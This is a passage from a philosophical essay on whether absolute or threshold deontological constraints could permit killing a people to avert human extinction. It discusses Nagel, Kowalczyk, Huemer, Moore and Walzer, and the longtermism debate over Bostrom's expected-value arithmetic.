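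Bennett also rightly rejects another of Anscombe's defences, that nobody can say in advance what options a government will have. An absolutist has already said that the options don't matter, so Bennett asks why she should "go on about them". But he goes too far when he compares the rule against killing to a rule against ever leaving a bucket in a hallway. Everyone can see why killing is usually wrong, even if they can't see why it always would be.

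### Jim and the guilt that remains

Williams's botanist, Jim, faces a small version of the trade. The captain's men will shoot all twenty villagers unless Jim shoots one himself, so the one he would shoot dies either way. If Jim agrees, each villager's chance of survival, before he picks someone, rises from zero to 19 in 20. The villagers understand this and beg him to accept.

Williams's doubts about the case rest partly on the idea that people are specially responsible for what they themselves do. If Jim refuses, the captain is the murderer and can't blame Jim for the twenty deaths. In the trade nobody else is responsible, because the disaster is not anyone's act, so Jim has an excuse for refusing that the person facing the trade lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a deontological view on which Jim could choose which villager should die if someone else did the shooting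 for their own purposes. The villagers would fare the same, so these deontologists must be objecting to Jim's part in the killing.

If Jim shoots, it would be strange for him to go back to collecting plants as if he had only made a good bargain. One explanation is that the act was justified but the dead man still has a claim on him. That claim was outweighed by a stronger one, as the duty not to lie was in Hare's imagined case of deceiving the border guards. Jim might then owe the man's family an apology, or at least the truth. After the trade, nobody from the destroyed people would be left to receive either, although the person who accepted it could try to preserve that people's books and songs.

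Nagel goes further and thinks people should obey absolute prohibitions unless the reasons for breaking them are "overpoweringly weighty and extremely certain". The reasons in the trade meet that standard, so a person may have no choice but to do something terrible. She still can't claim that it was justified, because "It does not become all right." Nagel keeps the ban and gives up the no-losers principle, but he doesn't conclude that she should refuse the trade.

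Nagel compares her position with that of someone who becomes engaged to two people and has to break a promise to at least one of them. That person is to blame for his situation, but Nagel thinks an innocent person could also end up in one where every course is wrong. He sees no contradiction in this, only a conflict with the assumption that people can always do what they ought to do.

This view probably describes how many people would feel after accepting the trade better than either utilitarianism or strict absolutism does, but it is less helpful to someone who hasn't chosen yet. If both courses are wrong, she still needs to know which to take, as Hare complained with his example of the rat in the maze. She could choose the less wrong one, but then calling an act wrong no longer means that she should avoid it, only that she will feel guilty about it.

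### Childlessness and carriers

In the case where humanity is dying out through childlessness, destroying the 10 million would reverse this. But if she refuses, nobody dies early. Killing the 10 million would be much worse for them than letting them grow old, so the description no longer fits this case. A person can therefore accept both the ban and the no-losers principle, and still refuse.

Contractualists would probably change their answer even if the childlessness were involuntary, for example because an infection had made everyone infertile. People who want children would have a complaint if she refused, but each of the 10 million would have a stronger complaint if she accepted, because losing one's life is generally worse than losing the chance to have a child. Contractualists compare these complaints one at a time, so the number of people who want children makes no difference.

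Suppose instead that the 10 million are the danger, because they all unknowingly carry a virus that will soon kill them and everyone else. They have done nothing wrong, but absolutists don't always use "innocent" to mean blameless. Anscombe uses it to mean "not harming". Nagel, who follows her, says that soldiers may kill a morally pure conscript who is driving a tank at them, but not a wicked hairdresser who supports the war. On this definition the carriers may not be innocent, so the ban on killing the innocent might not protect them.

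Neither philosopher has to accept that result. Nagel thinks an attack on a soldier should aim at what makes him dangerous, such as his weapons, and not at his existence as a human being, but the carriers are dangerous just because they are alive. Anscombe allows a state to kill people if fighting them is the only way to stop what they are doing, such as rioting. But she counts every defenceless person except convicted criminals as innocent, and the carriers are defenceless.

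A better argument for killing the carriers is that they resemble the man on the rope, who will soon die and take someone with him. Killing them may not even be genocide, since the killer would spare any member of the people who was healthy. In practice, though, perpetrators of genocide have often described their victims as a disease.

### A lottery and three suitcases

The worldwide lottery would lower everyone's risk of death from certainty to 1 in 830. The people who lost would be no worse off than if she had refused, and unlike the victims of the trade, they would have had a chance of surviving.

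In a harder version, the victims would live if she refused to act. Suppose the disaster will spare 10 million people at random but leave them infertile, so that humanity ends with them. Nobody knows who they are, and she can stop the disaster only by setting off a device that kills exactly those people. Setting it off would cut each person's risk of death from 829 in 830 to 1 in 830.

Kowalczyk discusses the same problem with three people, each inside a suitcase. A runaway trolley is heading for two of the suitcases, and the third is on a footbridge above the track. Someone can push the third suitcase onto the track to stop the trolley, but nobody knows who is in which suitcase. Pushing it lowers each person's risk of death from 2 in 3 to 1 in 3. A deontologist may be tempted to allow this because it is in everyone's interest, but to forbid it if everyone can see who is on the bridge.

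Kowalczyk argues that this compromise fails when choices take time. Suppose the person at the lever has to start pushing at noon because it is rusty, and everyone will peek out of their suitcases by one o'clock. At noon it is in everyone's interest that she push. At one she sees that A is on the bridge, and the compromise requires her to stop. B and C die anyway, and A has been badly frightened to no one's benefit.

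She could plan ahead, but that causes a different problem. In another version, the lever works instantly, and she can push it at noon or at one. Pushing it at noon would distress the two survivors, who would have to listen to the victim's screams for an hour. She knows she won't be willing to push it once she has seen who is on the bridge, so she pushes it at noon to avoid finding out.

Thomson once held that she could wait and then carry out the plan that had been in everyone's interest at noon. Kowalczyk objects that this makes the distant past too important. If someone foresaw the whole situation in 1990, it shouldn't matter now whether he also foresaw who would be in which suitcase. It is also unclear what counts as knowing who is inside. *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* credits Caspar Hare with the example of an ear sticking out through a crack in the suitcase.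 It is hard to believe that pushing becomes wrong once she can see some exact amount of a person.

Absolutists avoid these problems by refusing to push in either case. Kowalczyk answers the absolutists by adding a second track with its own trolley and three suitcases full of sand. One button moves A to the matching place on the second track and stops the second trolley by toppling whatever is on the second bridge. This lowers A's risk from 2 in 3 to 1 in 3 and affects nobody else. Two more buttons do the same for B and C. Pressing all three has the same result as pushing the lever.

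Pressing any one of these buttons is hard to object to, because doing so is in the interest of the only person it affects. An absolutist can say that pressing one button gives one person a better chance, as a risky operation does, whereas pressing all three uses one person to save two others. But this implies that each press improves on the situation before it, even though pressing all three is worse than pressing none. The large version with infertile survivors raises the same difficulty. An absolutist who refuses there can't say she is refusing for anyone's sake, because everyone would have asked her to accept.

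### Killing only those who would die anyway

The trade seems to call for a simpler compromise that keeps the constraint against killing but allows exceptions when nobody loses. Kowalczyk argues that this is unstable too. In his example, everyone can see who is where. A, B and C take turns on the bridge, and then A briefly returns to it. An agent can push whoever is on the bridge, which saves the other two, or leave, which stops the rotation and lets the trolley kill the two on the track. If the agent leaves at the very start, A also suffers a mild trauma.

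| What she does | Who dies | Why it beats the option above |
|---|---|---|
| Wait until the end | B and C | |
| Push C | C | It saves B, and C would die anyway |
| Leave while C is on the bridge | A and B | It avoids killing C, who can live |
| Push B | B | It saves A, and B would die anyway |
| Leave while B is on the bridge | A and C | It avoids killing B, who can live |
| Push A | A | It saves C, and A would die anyway |
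| Leave at the start | B and C | It avoids killing A, who can live |

Waiting until the end is better than leaving at the start, because the same people die but A is spared the trauma. So every option is worse than some other option. Kowalczyk shows that if the agent expects to act permissibly at each later stage, she has to leave at the start. That is worse for A than waiting and better for nobody, which is what the exception was supposed to prevent.

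A deontologist could narrow the exception, so that she may kill people only if they would have died whatever she had done from the beginning. C doesn't meet this condition, because she could have saved C by leaving earlier. The same goes for A and B, so she may not push anyone, and the cycle disappears. But after she has missed her chance to save C, she must also let B die, even though pushing C would no longer make C worse off. In the trade, she could never have saved the 10 million, so even this stricter exception would allow her to accept.

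## Prohibitions that give way when enough is at stake

An exception for killing people who would have died anyway applies however much or little good the killing does, so it permits killing to cure a headache as well as the trade. Anyone who accepts the trade because it saves 8.29 billion people needs an exception that depends on the stakes. Threshold deontology, the usual middle position between absolutism and consequentialism, provides one by holding that constraints apply only until enough is at stake.

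Johnson (2019), in *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, shows the appeal of this view with two cases. Leona faces the surgeon's choice in Transplant. Janik discovers that nuclear devices are about to kill everyone from Washington to Boston, and he can stop them only by removing a detonator from inside an innocent bystander, who will die as a result. Many people think that Leona must not kill and that Janik may. An absolutist about killing has to forbid both acts, and a consequentialist who counts lives has to require both.

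In a footnote to *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick asked whether side constraints are absolute or whether people may violate them to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". He withheld judgement, though Huemer notes that some readers take him for an absolutist. Nozick had good reason to withhold it, because he based constraints on the idea that people are ends and not merely means, and the bystander doesn't stop being an end when millions of lives depend on his death. A threshold deontologist therefore has to explain why killing him becomes permissible when enough lives are at stake.

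### Moore on torture and Walzer on war

In his 1989 article "Torture and the Balance of Evils", the legal philosopher Michael Moore declared himself a threshold deontologist. As Alexander (2000) summarises the view in *Deontology at the Threshold*, nobody may torture an innocent person to save two or three others from torture or death, but if enough people are at risk, torture becomes permissible and perhaps mandatory. Preventing something horrible does more to justify torture than making people very well off does. Moore compares a constraint to a dam, which has water behind it at every level but lets none past until the water reaches the top.

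Moore's main argument is that absolutism gives the wrong answer in extreme cases. He denies that someone should allow a nuclear war rather than torture one innocent person. Sunstein's doubts about intuitions in exotic cases apply to this intuition, but they apply equally to the intuition that torture is wrong even then.

Michael Walzer proposed a different kind of threshold in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He thought armies must not deliberately attack civilians except in a "supreme emergency", a phrase he took from Winston Churchill. The danger must be close and of a horrifying kind, such as the enslavement or destruction of a whole political community, and not just ordinary defeat. Walzer thought Britain may have met both conditions when it faced Nazi Germany almost alone and had no effective weapon except its bombers. The emergency had passed long before the heaviest raids on German cities,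 so it could not justify the bombing of Dresden in 1945.

Walzer's threshold is a kind of loss rather than a number of lives, so he doesn't have to defend one number over another. But it is unclear why a government may kill foreign civilians to save its own community when their lives matter just as much. One answer is that the threshold depends on who is acting. Löschke (2025), in *Agent-Relative Deontological Thresholds*, defends a version of this view with an example from the film *Death in Brunswick*. A man attacks Carl and dies on the fork Carl is holding. Carl's best friend Dave hides the body and lies to the widow. Löschke thinks Dave may do this for Carl, though a stranger may not, because seeing Carl go to prison would be a moral catastrophe for Dave in particular.

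This is a weak justification for bombing cities. Löschke's explanation relies on friends knowing each other's characters firsthand, and nobody knows a nation that way. The trade doesn't have this problem because the disaster threatens every community, including the one she would destroy.

### A fixed number or a ratio

Suppose that killing k people would save s others. A threshold deontologist could state the condition for killing in either of two ways:

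- **Fixed number**: s must be at least T, however many people she kills.
- **Ratio**: s divided by k must be at least R.

The table applies both rules to four choices, with T set at 1 million lives and R at 1,000. Both figures are invented.

| Choice | Saved for each person killed | Fixed number | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill 1 to save 1,000 | 1,000 | forbids | allows |
| Kill 900,000 to save 1 million | 1.1 | allows | forbids |
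| Kill 1 million to save the other 8.299 billion | 8,299 | allows | allows |
| Kill 10 million to save the other 8.29 billion | 829 | allows | forbids |

The second row shows the weakness of a fixed number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is unclear how people should reason past the threshold. If they then only count lives, it is permissible to kill 900,000 people to save 1 million, which hardly anyone who believes in constraints would accept. A ratio avoids this because the number who must benefit grows with the number of victims.

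But a ratio has strange implications for extinction. With R at 1,000 and 8.3 billion people alive, she may destroy a people of up to about 8.29 million to save the rest of humanity, but if that people has 8.4 million members, she must let everyone die. The rule is also stricter when humanity is smaller. If an earlier catastrophe had left only 5,000 human beings and she had to kill five to save the rest, she would save only 999 for each person killed, so she would have to let humanity end.

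Christopher Wonnell, a law professor, noticed the problem when replying to two scholars who had written thresholds as mathematical functions. In *Deontology, Thresholds, and Efficiency*, Wonnell (2011) suggests that we might let someone kill ten innocents only if this would save ten thousand. But that ratio of a thousand to one would also rule out an atomic bomb that killed 10 million people and saved a human race of 7 billion, which might seem quite inappropriate. He thinks the two issues are morally separate and that no linear rule fits both.

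A rule could fit both if the number of lives that must be saved per victim fell as the number of victims rose, for example from 1,000 with ten victims to 100 with 10 million. But each victim of a massacre would then have less protection than someone killed in a small group. That is hard to defend, and it conflicts with the common view that destroying a people needs *more* justification per victim than other killing.

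### Adding future people

Whether she may accept the trade also depends on who counts as saved. If only the living count, the ratio is 829 and she must refuse. She could accept if humanity's final value is included, which gave the earlier ratio of 1,329, or if Sagan's 500 trillion future people count in full, which gave about 50 million.

Future people can change the answer even if each counts for very little. To reach 1,000 lives for each victim, she needs another 1.71 billion, and at Sagan's rate of 50 million births a year, more people than that would be born in the first 35 years. If all 500 trillion future lives are included, each needs to count for only about one 290,000th of a present life.

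If future lives count in full, the threshold gives living people almost no protection. Suppose that someone could keep humanity going only by killing 99 per cent of the people alive, about 8.2 billion, and that the 83 million survivors would have 500 trillion descendants. That is roughly 61,000 future lives for each person killed, so a threshold of 1,000 lives per person killed would permit the killing.

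A threshold deontologist who wants to avoid this can use the distinction in Moore's view between preventing something horrible and making people well off. People who are never conceived suffer nothing horrible. If only threatened harms count towards the threshold, the missing 500 trillion are excluded and the figure returns to 829. This seems to fit the reasons for having a threshold better, since Janik's case is persuasive because millions of people are about to die. But someone who holds the further-loss view must then either account for future lives in some other way or accept that most of what makes extinction bad can't help to justify breaking a constraint.

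### Alexander's objections

Alexander mainly objects that thresholds are arbitrary. If torture becomes permissible once it would save 1,000 people, why is the threshold not 900 or 2,000? He suspects that deontologists add the threshold only to escape counterexamples, and that nothing in their theory supports it.

Moore (2018), in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, answers that the more stringent obligation always prevails, so the same principle applies on both sides of the threshold. Below it, the duty not to torture is more stringent than the duty to save the people in danger, but above the threshold it is less stringent. The threshold is then just the point where this order reverses, and not an extra part of the theory.

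This answers the charge that thresholds are foreign to deontology, but it does not show where the threshold lies. Ordinary promises have no exact threshold either. A man who has promised to meet a friend for lunch should break the promise to help an injured stranger, but not to help a stranger who has only dropped a glove. Nobody can say exactly how bad the injury has to be, yet people don't conclude from this that promises don't matter. The lack of an exact threshold is more troubling in the trade only because so much depends on it.

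Alexander also describes cases near the threshold at which a prohibition gives way. He assumes that torture becomes permissible when it would save 100 people. In one case, a terrorist has hidden a bomb and 99 hostages, and the police hold his innocent mother. With only 99 lives at stake, they are not permitted to torture her, so they lure a man in a wheelchair close to the bomb to bring the number to 100. They then torture the mother, the terrorist relents, and everyone survives. Even the man in the wheelchair benefits, because the explosion might have injured him where he was before. The hostages therefore seem to have had reason to hope that one more person would be put in danger.

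A defender can say that the police wronged the man by using him to obtain permission for torture, and that nobody should be able to create a permission in this way. But the people already in danger could still hope that someone would wander in by accident. This hope is less absurd than Alexander suggests. If a lifeboat crew goes out only for groups of ten, nine people in the water will wish for a tenth. They have reason to complain that the rule is harsh, but the rule isn't contradictory.

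Nobody can use this trick in the trade, because everyone on Earth is already in danger. But people alive now would still have reason to wish that another 1.8 billion people were in danger with them. If the world had 10.1 billion people instead of 8.3 billion, killing 10 million people would save 1,009 for each one killed, so a rule requiring a ratio of 1,000 would permit it.

In another of Alexander's cases, there are 100 hostages in separate places. After some torture the terrorist reveals where one of them is, which leaves 99 in danger. If the police now have to stop, they will have tortured the mother to save only one person. One reply is that the threshold applies to the whole course of action, which will save 100 people, so the police may finish what they started. But suppose a second team of officers now takes over. If they are starting a new course of action, they are not permitted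 to continue the torture, even though the first team would have been and nothing has changed for the mother or the 99 hostages.

Alexander's deepest objection is that once a threshold is reached, the people whose sacrifice would save others become "expendable resources". Johnson replies that the constraint still applies even then. She borrows Thomson's distinction between infringing a right, which can be permissible, and violating it, which can't. She compares Janik with Claudia, a rich woman who saves 10,000 people by giving away a million dollars. Claudia can simply be proud, but if Janik kills the bystander to save a net total of 10,000 people and feels the same way, something is wrong with him. Johnson thinks he should feel "tragic-remorse", a mixture of guilt, pride and anguish, and should try to commemorate the person he killed.

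This resembles Nagel's view of the trade, but Johnson thinks Janik acts rightly, whereas Nagel denies that such an act becomes all right. Johnson's view is more useful to someone who still has to choose. It would be little comfort to the bystander, who dies either way, but it explains how a person can kill him without thinking of him as a resource.

### Huemer's two dials

Huemer's paradox applies to every deontologist, with or without a threshold. It relies on three principles:

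- **Weak Deontology**: some ways of harming a person are wrong even when they give others a greater benefit, if the benefit is of the same kind and roughly the same size.
- **Individuation Independence**: whether some behaviour is permissible can't depend on whether we count it as one action or two.
- **Two Wrongs**: if A is wrong, and B is wrong for someone who also does A, then doing the two together is wrong.

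The words "for someone who also does A" matter because two acts that would each be wrong alone can be permissible together. In Huemer's example, Sam has to cut a red wire and a blue wire at the same moment to defuse a bomb. Cutting only one would set it off, but cutting both is fine, because once he is cutting the red wire he ought to cut the blue one.

Mary works in a prison where two innocent prisoners, A and B, are receiving electric shocks. She can't stop the shocks, but she can turn two dials. The first increases A's pain and reduces B's by twice as much, and the second increases B's pain and reduces A's by twice as much. She turns one and then the other.

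| | A's pain | B's pain |
|---|---|---|
| Before Mary acts | 3 | 3 |
| After the first dial | 4 | 1 |
| After both dials | 2 | 2 |

Turning the first dial tortures A to help B, so it is wrong according to Weak Deontology. Turning the second tortures B to help A, which is wrong even though she has already turned the first. Two Wrongs then implies that it is wrong to turn both. Yet turning both leaves each prisoner better off and affects nobody else. If a single dial had the same result, she should obviously turn it, and Individuation Independence implies that it can't matter whether she needs one movement or two.

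Lowering the threshold doesn't avoid this problem. Suppose a deontologist requires only that the benefit be 1.5 times the harm, and each dial adds one unit of pain to one prisoner while removing 1.2 units from the other. Each turn is still wrong, but turning both dials leaves each prisoner 0.2 units better off. The same construction works for any required ratio above 1.

The most natural reply is that both prisoners would agree. Each could consent to having his own dial turned on condition that Mary turns the other. But Huemer imagines that each is so indignant at being tortured that he consents only to the setting that is best for him. Mary may then do nothing, although both men would rather she turned both dials than neither. Huemer compares them to someone who would rather be punched by a mugger than shot, but hasn't agreed to be punched.

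A deontologist could instead say that an act isn't wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together benefit everyone they affect. Huemer thinks this is ad hoc. In his test case, Mary finds A's pain at 4 and B's at 1, but has lost her memory and doesn't know whether she or another guard caused the difference. On the deontologist's view, she would need to find out who caused it before she could know whether to turn the second dial. But the prisoners are in the same position either way, and presumably have the same rights. The second team of officers in the hostage case faces the same difficulty.

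Huemer also imagines that Mary turns only the first dial, leaves her job, and meets the same two prisoners ten years later in another prison, where she turns only the second. Most deontologists would call both acts wrong. He asks why shortening the delay to one second should matter.

A deontologist can resist that last step. Two acts can belong to one plan for the good of both prisoners if they are a second apart, but usually not if they are a decade apart, even if there is no exact point at which the connection disappears. The memory case and any version with more than one agent are harder to answer. *Should Deontologists Assist With Wrongdoing?* presents a related puzzle with two perpetrators and two victims, so that neither perpetrator can appeal to a plan of her own. According to the essay, Huemer, himself a deontologist, has no good solution.

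In his 2009 paper, Huemer calls consequentialism the only natural way to resolve the paradox, since a consequentialist approves of each turn and of both together. A consequentialist would also approve when a doctor kills a healthy patient for his organs, and Huemer admits he can do little to ease this discomfort. The paradox is a reason to be less sure of constraints in general, but not to prefer absolutism to a threshold, because an absolutist about torture must also leave both prisoners in greater pain.

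### Vague lines, rising lines and values without a common scale

Many threshold deontologists would reject a sharp line such as 1,000. They could say that "enough lives" is vague in the way that "bald" is, with clear cases at either end and no exact boundary between them. Or they could replace the line with a range, so that killing might, for example, be wrong if it saves fewer than 500 people per victim, optional between 500 and 2,000, and required above that. At 829, the person in the trade may then either accept or refuse. This matches the hesitation many people feel, but a range has two boundaries to defend instead of one.

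Vagueness explains why nobody can name the exact number, but Alexander also wants to know why the line falls in that region. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* discusses a parallel problem about how much of some property, such as sentience, a being needs to matter morally. The paper rejects the reply that such thresholds are merely vague, and argues that crossing one makes only a moderate difference. A deontologist could adopt this idea for blame, so that someone who kills at a ratio of 990 is only slightly more blameworthy than someone who kills at 1,010. The idea helps less with deciding whether to destroy a people, because she must either do it or refrain.

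Another way to set the threshold is to let it rise with the seriousness of the wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a sliding scale, and observes that it should take much less to justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby. That is clearly right, but a deontologist with a sliding scale may act exactly like a consequentialist who gives extra weight to the harms she causes herself. With a ratio of 1,000, for instance, she acts as if each death she causes were 1,000 times as bad as one she allows. Critics call this a collapse into consequentialism. The label seems unimportant, since she would still refuse to kill one person to stop five murders.

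A third group of critics thinks that no threshold is possible because rights and lives saved have no common scale, but some comparisons don't need one. The American philosopher Ruth Chang points out that someone who can't rank Mozart against Michelangelo can still be sure that Mozart was more creative than a talentless painter. Similarly, someone may be unable to weigh killing one person against saving 50 and still be sure that saving 8 billion is enough to justify it. Without a common scale, the threshold is therefore better understood as a wide range than as a sharp line, and the extreme cases lie beyond that range.

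A recent proposal bases the threshold on what people could agree to. In *A contractualist approach to threshold deontology*, Nissan-Rozen, Nisan and Nisan (2026) consider governments that promise oil and gas companies stable taxes, then break the promise when profits soar. After companies found a large gas field off Israel in 2009, for example, the state more than doubled its total share. The paper models the relationship as a repeated game between the two sides. Under certain conditions, no arrangement in which the government always keeps its word is stable, but one can be stable if the government breaks its word only in extreme circumstances and the companies keep investing afterwards. The promise therefore contained an unspoken exception from the start. How extreme the circumstances must be depends on the sums at stake, the uncertainty, and how much the government cares about the long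 run.

Unlike most accounts, this one gives a reason for a particular threshold. But Nissan-Rozen and colleagues don't expect it to work for every rule, and it is hard to see how it could work for genocide. The arrangement is stable because both sides expect to keep dealing with each other, which is impossible once one side has been destroyed.

### Whether less than extinction could justify genocide

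The ratio rule protects small peoples least. With R at 1,000, someone may destroy a people of 1,000 to save 1 million strangers, but may not destroy a people of 10 million to save everyone else on Earth. If part of what makes genocide wrong is the loss of the people itself, as Lemkin and Arendt thought, that part doesn't shrink with the population. A better rule would add a fixed amount, G, for the people:

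- The number saved must be at least R × k + G.

Suppose R is 100 and G is 1 billion. Destroying a people of 1,000 is then permissible only if it saves just over 1 billion others, and destroying a people of 10 million only if it saves 2 billion. The trade easily meets this condition. So does destroying the 10 million to stop a plague that would kill 3 billion people but from which humanity would recover.

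Some readers who accept the trade will want to hold that only extinction could justify genocide. They can't defend this line by counting deaths. Suppose a disaster will kill 99 per cent of humanity, including all of the 10 million, unless the 10 million are killed first. Killing them would save about 821 people for each one killed, against 829 in the trade. A rule that required a minimum ratio could allow the trade and forbid this killing only if the minimum fell between those two numbers. So anyone who draws the line at extinction needs the further-loss view, and must let that view affect when constraints give way.

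Extinction is at least a natural threshold for setting a prohibition aside. It differs in kind from every smaller disaster, so nobody has to explain why the threshold is 1,000 deaths and not 900. But a person who sets the threshold there must refuse to destroy a group of people even if 8.2 billion people, including that group, will die as a result, because 83 million others will survive. That is hardly easier to accept than refusing to destroy the group even to prevent extinction.

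Walzer's reasoning suggests another way to set the threshold. If the survival of communities is what justifies breaking the rule against attacking civilians, it can't justify destroying one community to save another, since the loss would be the same. The threshold for genocide would have to be the destruction of more than one people. In the case of the six peoples, a threshold deontologist has to decide whether five are enough. Extinction would destroy thousands of peoples, so genocide to prevent it would meet the threshold, but so would genocide to prevent a disaster that destroyed half of the world's peoples and spared the rest.

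Both approaches put the threshold below extinction, which seems more credible than putting it at extinction, but neither determines how far below. To set it, a deontologist would first have to decide how much worse it is to kill than to let die, and how much the existence of a people matters apart from its members' lives. Wonnell warns that officials could exploit this freedom, because they can argue about both which acts a constraint covers and where it gives way. A threshold deontologist can respond as Hare did, by teaching "never commit genocide" without exceptions while believing that an exception is possible.

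## Killing a nation to remove a small chance of extinction

The person in the trade knows that everyone will die unless she acts. Most threats to humanity are less certain, and some are very unlikely. In his 2016 book *Here Be Dragons*, the Swedish mathematical statistician Olle Häggström imagines that the head of the CIA brings the president of the United States credible evidence that a lunatic in Germany is working on a doomsday weapon and intends to wipe out humanity. The man has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding, and nobody knows who or where he is. Häggström suggests that a president persuaded by one of Bostrom's arguments might do some arithmetic and launch a nuclear attack to kill everyone in Germany.

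The Germans have much more to lose than the 10 million in the trade, who would die anyway. If the president does nothing, the lunatic will almost certainly fail and the Germans will live. The case for attacking therefore rests entirely on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

### The arithmetic

Germany has about 84 million people. If only people alive today count, a one-in-a-million chance that the lunatic kills all 8.3 billion of them is an expected loss of 8,300 lives. The attack would then be absurd, because it would kill about 10,000 people for each life it could be expected to save.

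Bostrom also counts the people who could live in the future, and puts their number at 10^16 or more. One millionth of 10^16 is 10 billion, so the attack would save an expected 119 lives for each person it killed. The attack has the higher expected value if more than 84 million times one million lives, or 84 trillion (8.4 × 10^13), depend on humanity's survival.

| What counts | Lives at stake | Expected loss | Better to attack? | Probability at which attacking breaks even |
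|---|---|---|---|---|
| The living | 8.3 billion | 8,300 | no | 1 in 99 |
| The living, plus 5 billion for humanity's final value | 13.3 billion | 13,300 | no | 1 in 158 |
| Sagan's future people | 500 trillion | 500 million | yes | 1 in 6 million |
| Bostrom's future people | 10^16 | 10 billion | yes | 1 in 119 million |

The figure of 5 billion is the invented one from the earlier comparison of views about extinction.

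In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) makes much the same calculation for a company that releases an AI system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. He gets 8,000 expected deaths if only people now alive count, and 10 billion if he uses Bostrom's figure for future lives. He calls even the 8,000 "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product.

Suppose the world consisted of 99 countries of about Germany's size, each with its own lunatic. Destroying 98 of them would kill 8.2 billion people but remove a 98-in-a-million risk of extinction, saving an expected 980 billion lives on Bostrom's figure. By the same calculation, the president should destroy all 98, as long as the last country could rebuild.

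### Bostrom's estimate

The figure of 10^16 comes from Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. He supposes, like Parfit, that the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and that at least a billion people could live on it at a time. If each lives for about a century, that makes 10^16 lives. Bostrom treats this estimate as conservative because it leaves out space settlements and minds that run on computers. When he includes both, he reaches 10^54 years of human experience, or 10^52 lives of a hundred years.

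These are estimates of how many people *could* live, and the number who probably will may be far smaller. If humanity faces a 1 per cent risk of extinction every century, it can expect to last about 100 more centuries. With a constant population of 8.3 billion and lives of 100 years, that is 830 billion future people, about a hundredth of the 84 trillion needed for the attack to break even. To get above 84 trillion, the president has to assume that the risk will soon fall below roughly 1 in 10,000 per century and stay there. It may do so, but someone worried about doomsday weapons can't take that for granted.

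In *A Harmful Idea*, Torres quotes the philosopher Peter Singer's observation that Bostrom considers a life that never begins at least as great a loss as a death, if the two lives would have been equally long and good. On the equivalence view, the expected loss is again 8,300 lives.

*Philosophy Against the Present*, a critique of longtermism, quotes the best-known conclusion Bostrom draws from the figure, that cutting the risk of extinction "by a mere one millionth of one percentage point" is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. The lunatic poses a risk a hundred times larger than that. But Bostrom doesn't tell anyone to kill for such a reduction. His rule is to maximise the chance that humanity avoids extinction, and he offers it as a rule of thumb at best, because morality has other aims too. By his account, the president would be wrong to consider only the number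 of future lives at stake.

### Whether longtermism would justify mass murder

In 2021 Torres used Häggström's case in magazine essays attacking longtermism, arguing that people who took the view seriously could justify almost any atrocity. Torres's later defence of the essays cites Singer's warning that longtermism can provide "a rationale for doing almost anything" to help our species survive until it spreads beyond Earth.

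Torres objects mainly to counting people who will never exist. In one example, Joey hides a nuclear bomb in Manhattan that will kill a million people in 1,000 years, and Suzy invents a technology that will stop a million people from being born in 1,000 years. If only total well-being matters, and the missing lives would have been as good, Joey and Suzy do equal harm. Torres grants that many theories would permit torturing Joey to stop him, under ideal conditions that would almost never occur, but thinks torturing Suzy would be out of the question. Most readers will probably agree about Suzy, which shows that they don't treat a missed life as equal to a death, although they might still give it some weight. On Bostrom's figure, the attack has the higher expected value if each missed life counts for more than 1/119 of a death.

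Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher on existential risk, replied that Torres had revived a classic objection to every consequentialist theory, and that other theories face it too. He added that longtermists need not be utilitarians. He also found it odd to accuse them of favouring mass murder when they put so much effort into peace and disarmament.

Belfield is right that the problem isn't unique to longtermists. A consequentialist who counts only the living should attack Germany if the lunatic's chance of success is more than about 1 in 99. If future people count in full, using Bostrom's figure, a chance of 1 in 119 million is enough. That risk is more than a million times smaller, and Belfield's reply doesn't address the difference. He also argued that longtermists needn't rely on tiny probabilities, because the real risks are much larger and good policies might reduce them by several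 percentage points. This answers people who think longtermists worry about unrealistic risks, but it makes the charge of mass murder worse, because if the lunatic had a one-in-six chance, the president could justify the attack by counting only the living.

Avital Balwit, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, answered Torres at greater length. She said that longtermists take moral uncertainty seriously, which discourages extreme acts that only some moral views support. She also pointed out that longtermists themselves had warned against acting on expected value alone, and that Bostrom was among the first to do so.

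Whether moral uncertainty helps depends on how the president handles it. Suppose he is 99 per cent sure that only living people count and gives Bostrom's assumptions a 1 per cent chance of being right. If he multiplies the stakes on each view by his confidence in it, the future people still contribute 100 million expected lives, and he should attack. Balwit therefore needs a different method. For example, the president would refuse if he gave each moral view a share of the votes in proportion to its probability, regardless of how many lives are at stake on that view.

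Balwit also complained that Torres treats philosophy papers as policy advice. She wrote that if people usually read philosophy that way, they would worry about letting philosophy professors near trolleys. Torres answers that the study of existential risk has an activist side and has already influenced some of the most powerful people in the world. Torres also holds that a theory with a terrible implication is mistaken even if practical considerations always stop its holders from acting on it. That seems right about a theory that allows no exceptions. But longtermism needn't be such a theory, since a person can think the far future is enormously important and still think some acts are impermissible even to protect it.

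Häggström warned against taking Bostrom's argument literally as a guide to policy. In the forum discussion *Phil Torres' article*, he complains that Torres repeatedly cites this work in a way that suggests he shares Torres's opposition to longtermism. Debunking Denialism's *Harbingers of Doom* (2016), a hostile review of the last chapter of his book, reports that he strongly rejects the attack because he thinks some acts are ruled out whatever their expected value. The Swedish philosopher Bergström (2016), who also reviewed the book, finds that he is drawn to the idea of spending almost everything on preventing extinction but resists it. In his 2025 paper, Häggström says that longtermism has "a lot going for it" but has become an impractical detour in arguments about AI, because people already have reason to care about AI if it might kill everyone now alive.

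### Refusing to let tiny probabilities dominate

Many people initially think that a one-in-a-million chance is too small to justify anything so drastic. Bostrom's dialogue *Pascal's Mugging* (2009) gives a pure example of the underlying problem. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet, and promises in return to use magic powers to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at one in ten quadrillion. His expected gain is still 10^18 × 10^−16 = 100 days, and he values his wallet at only one day, so he hands it over.

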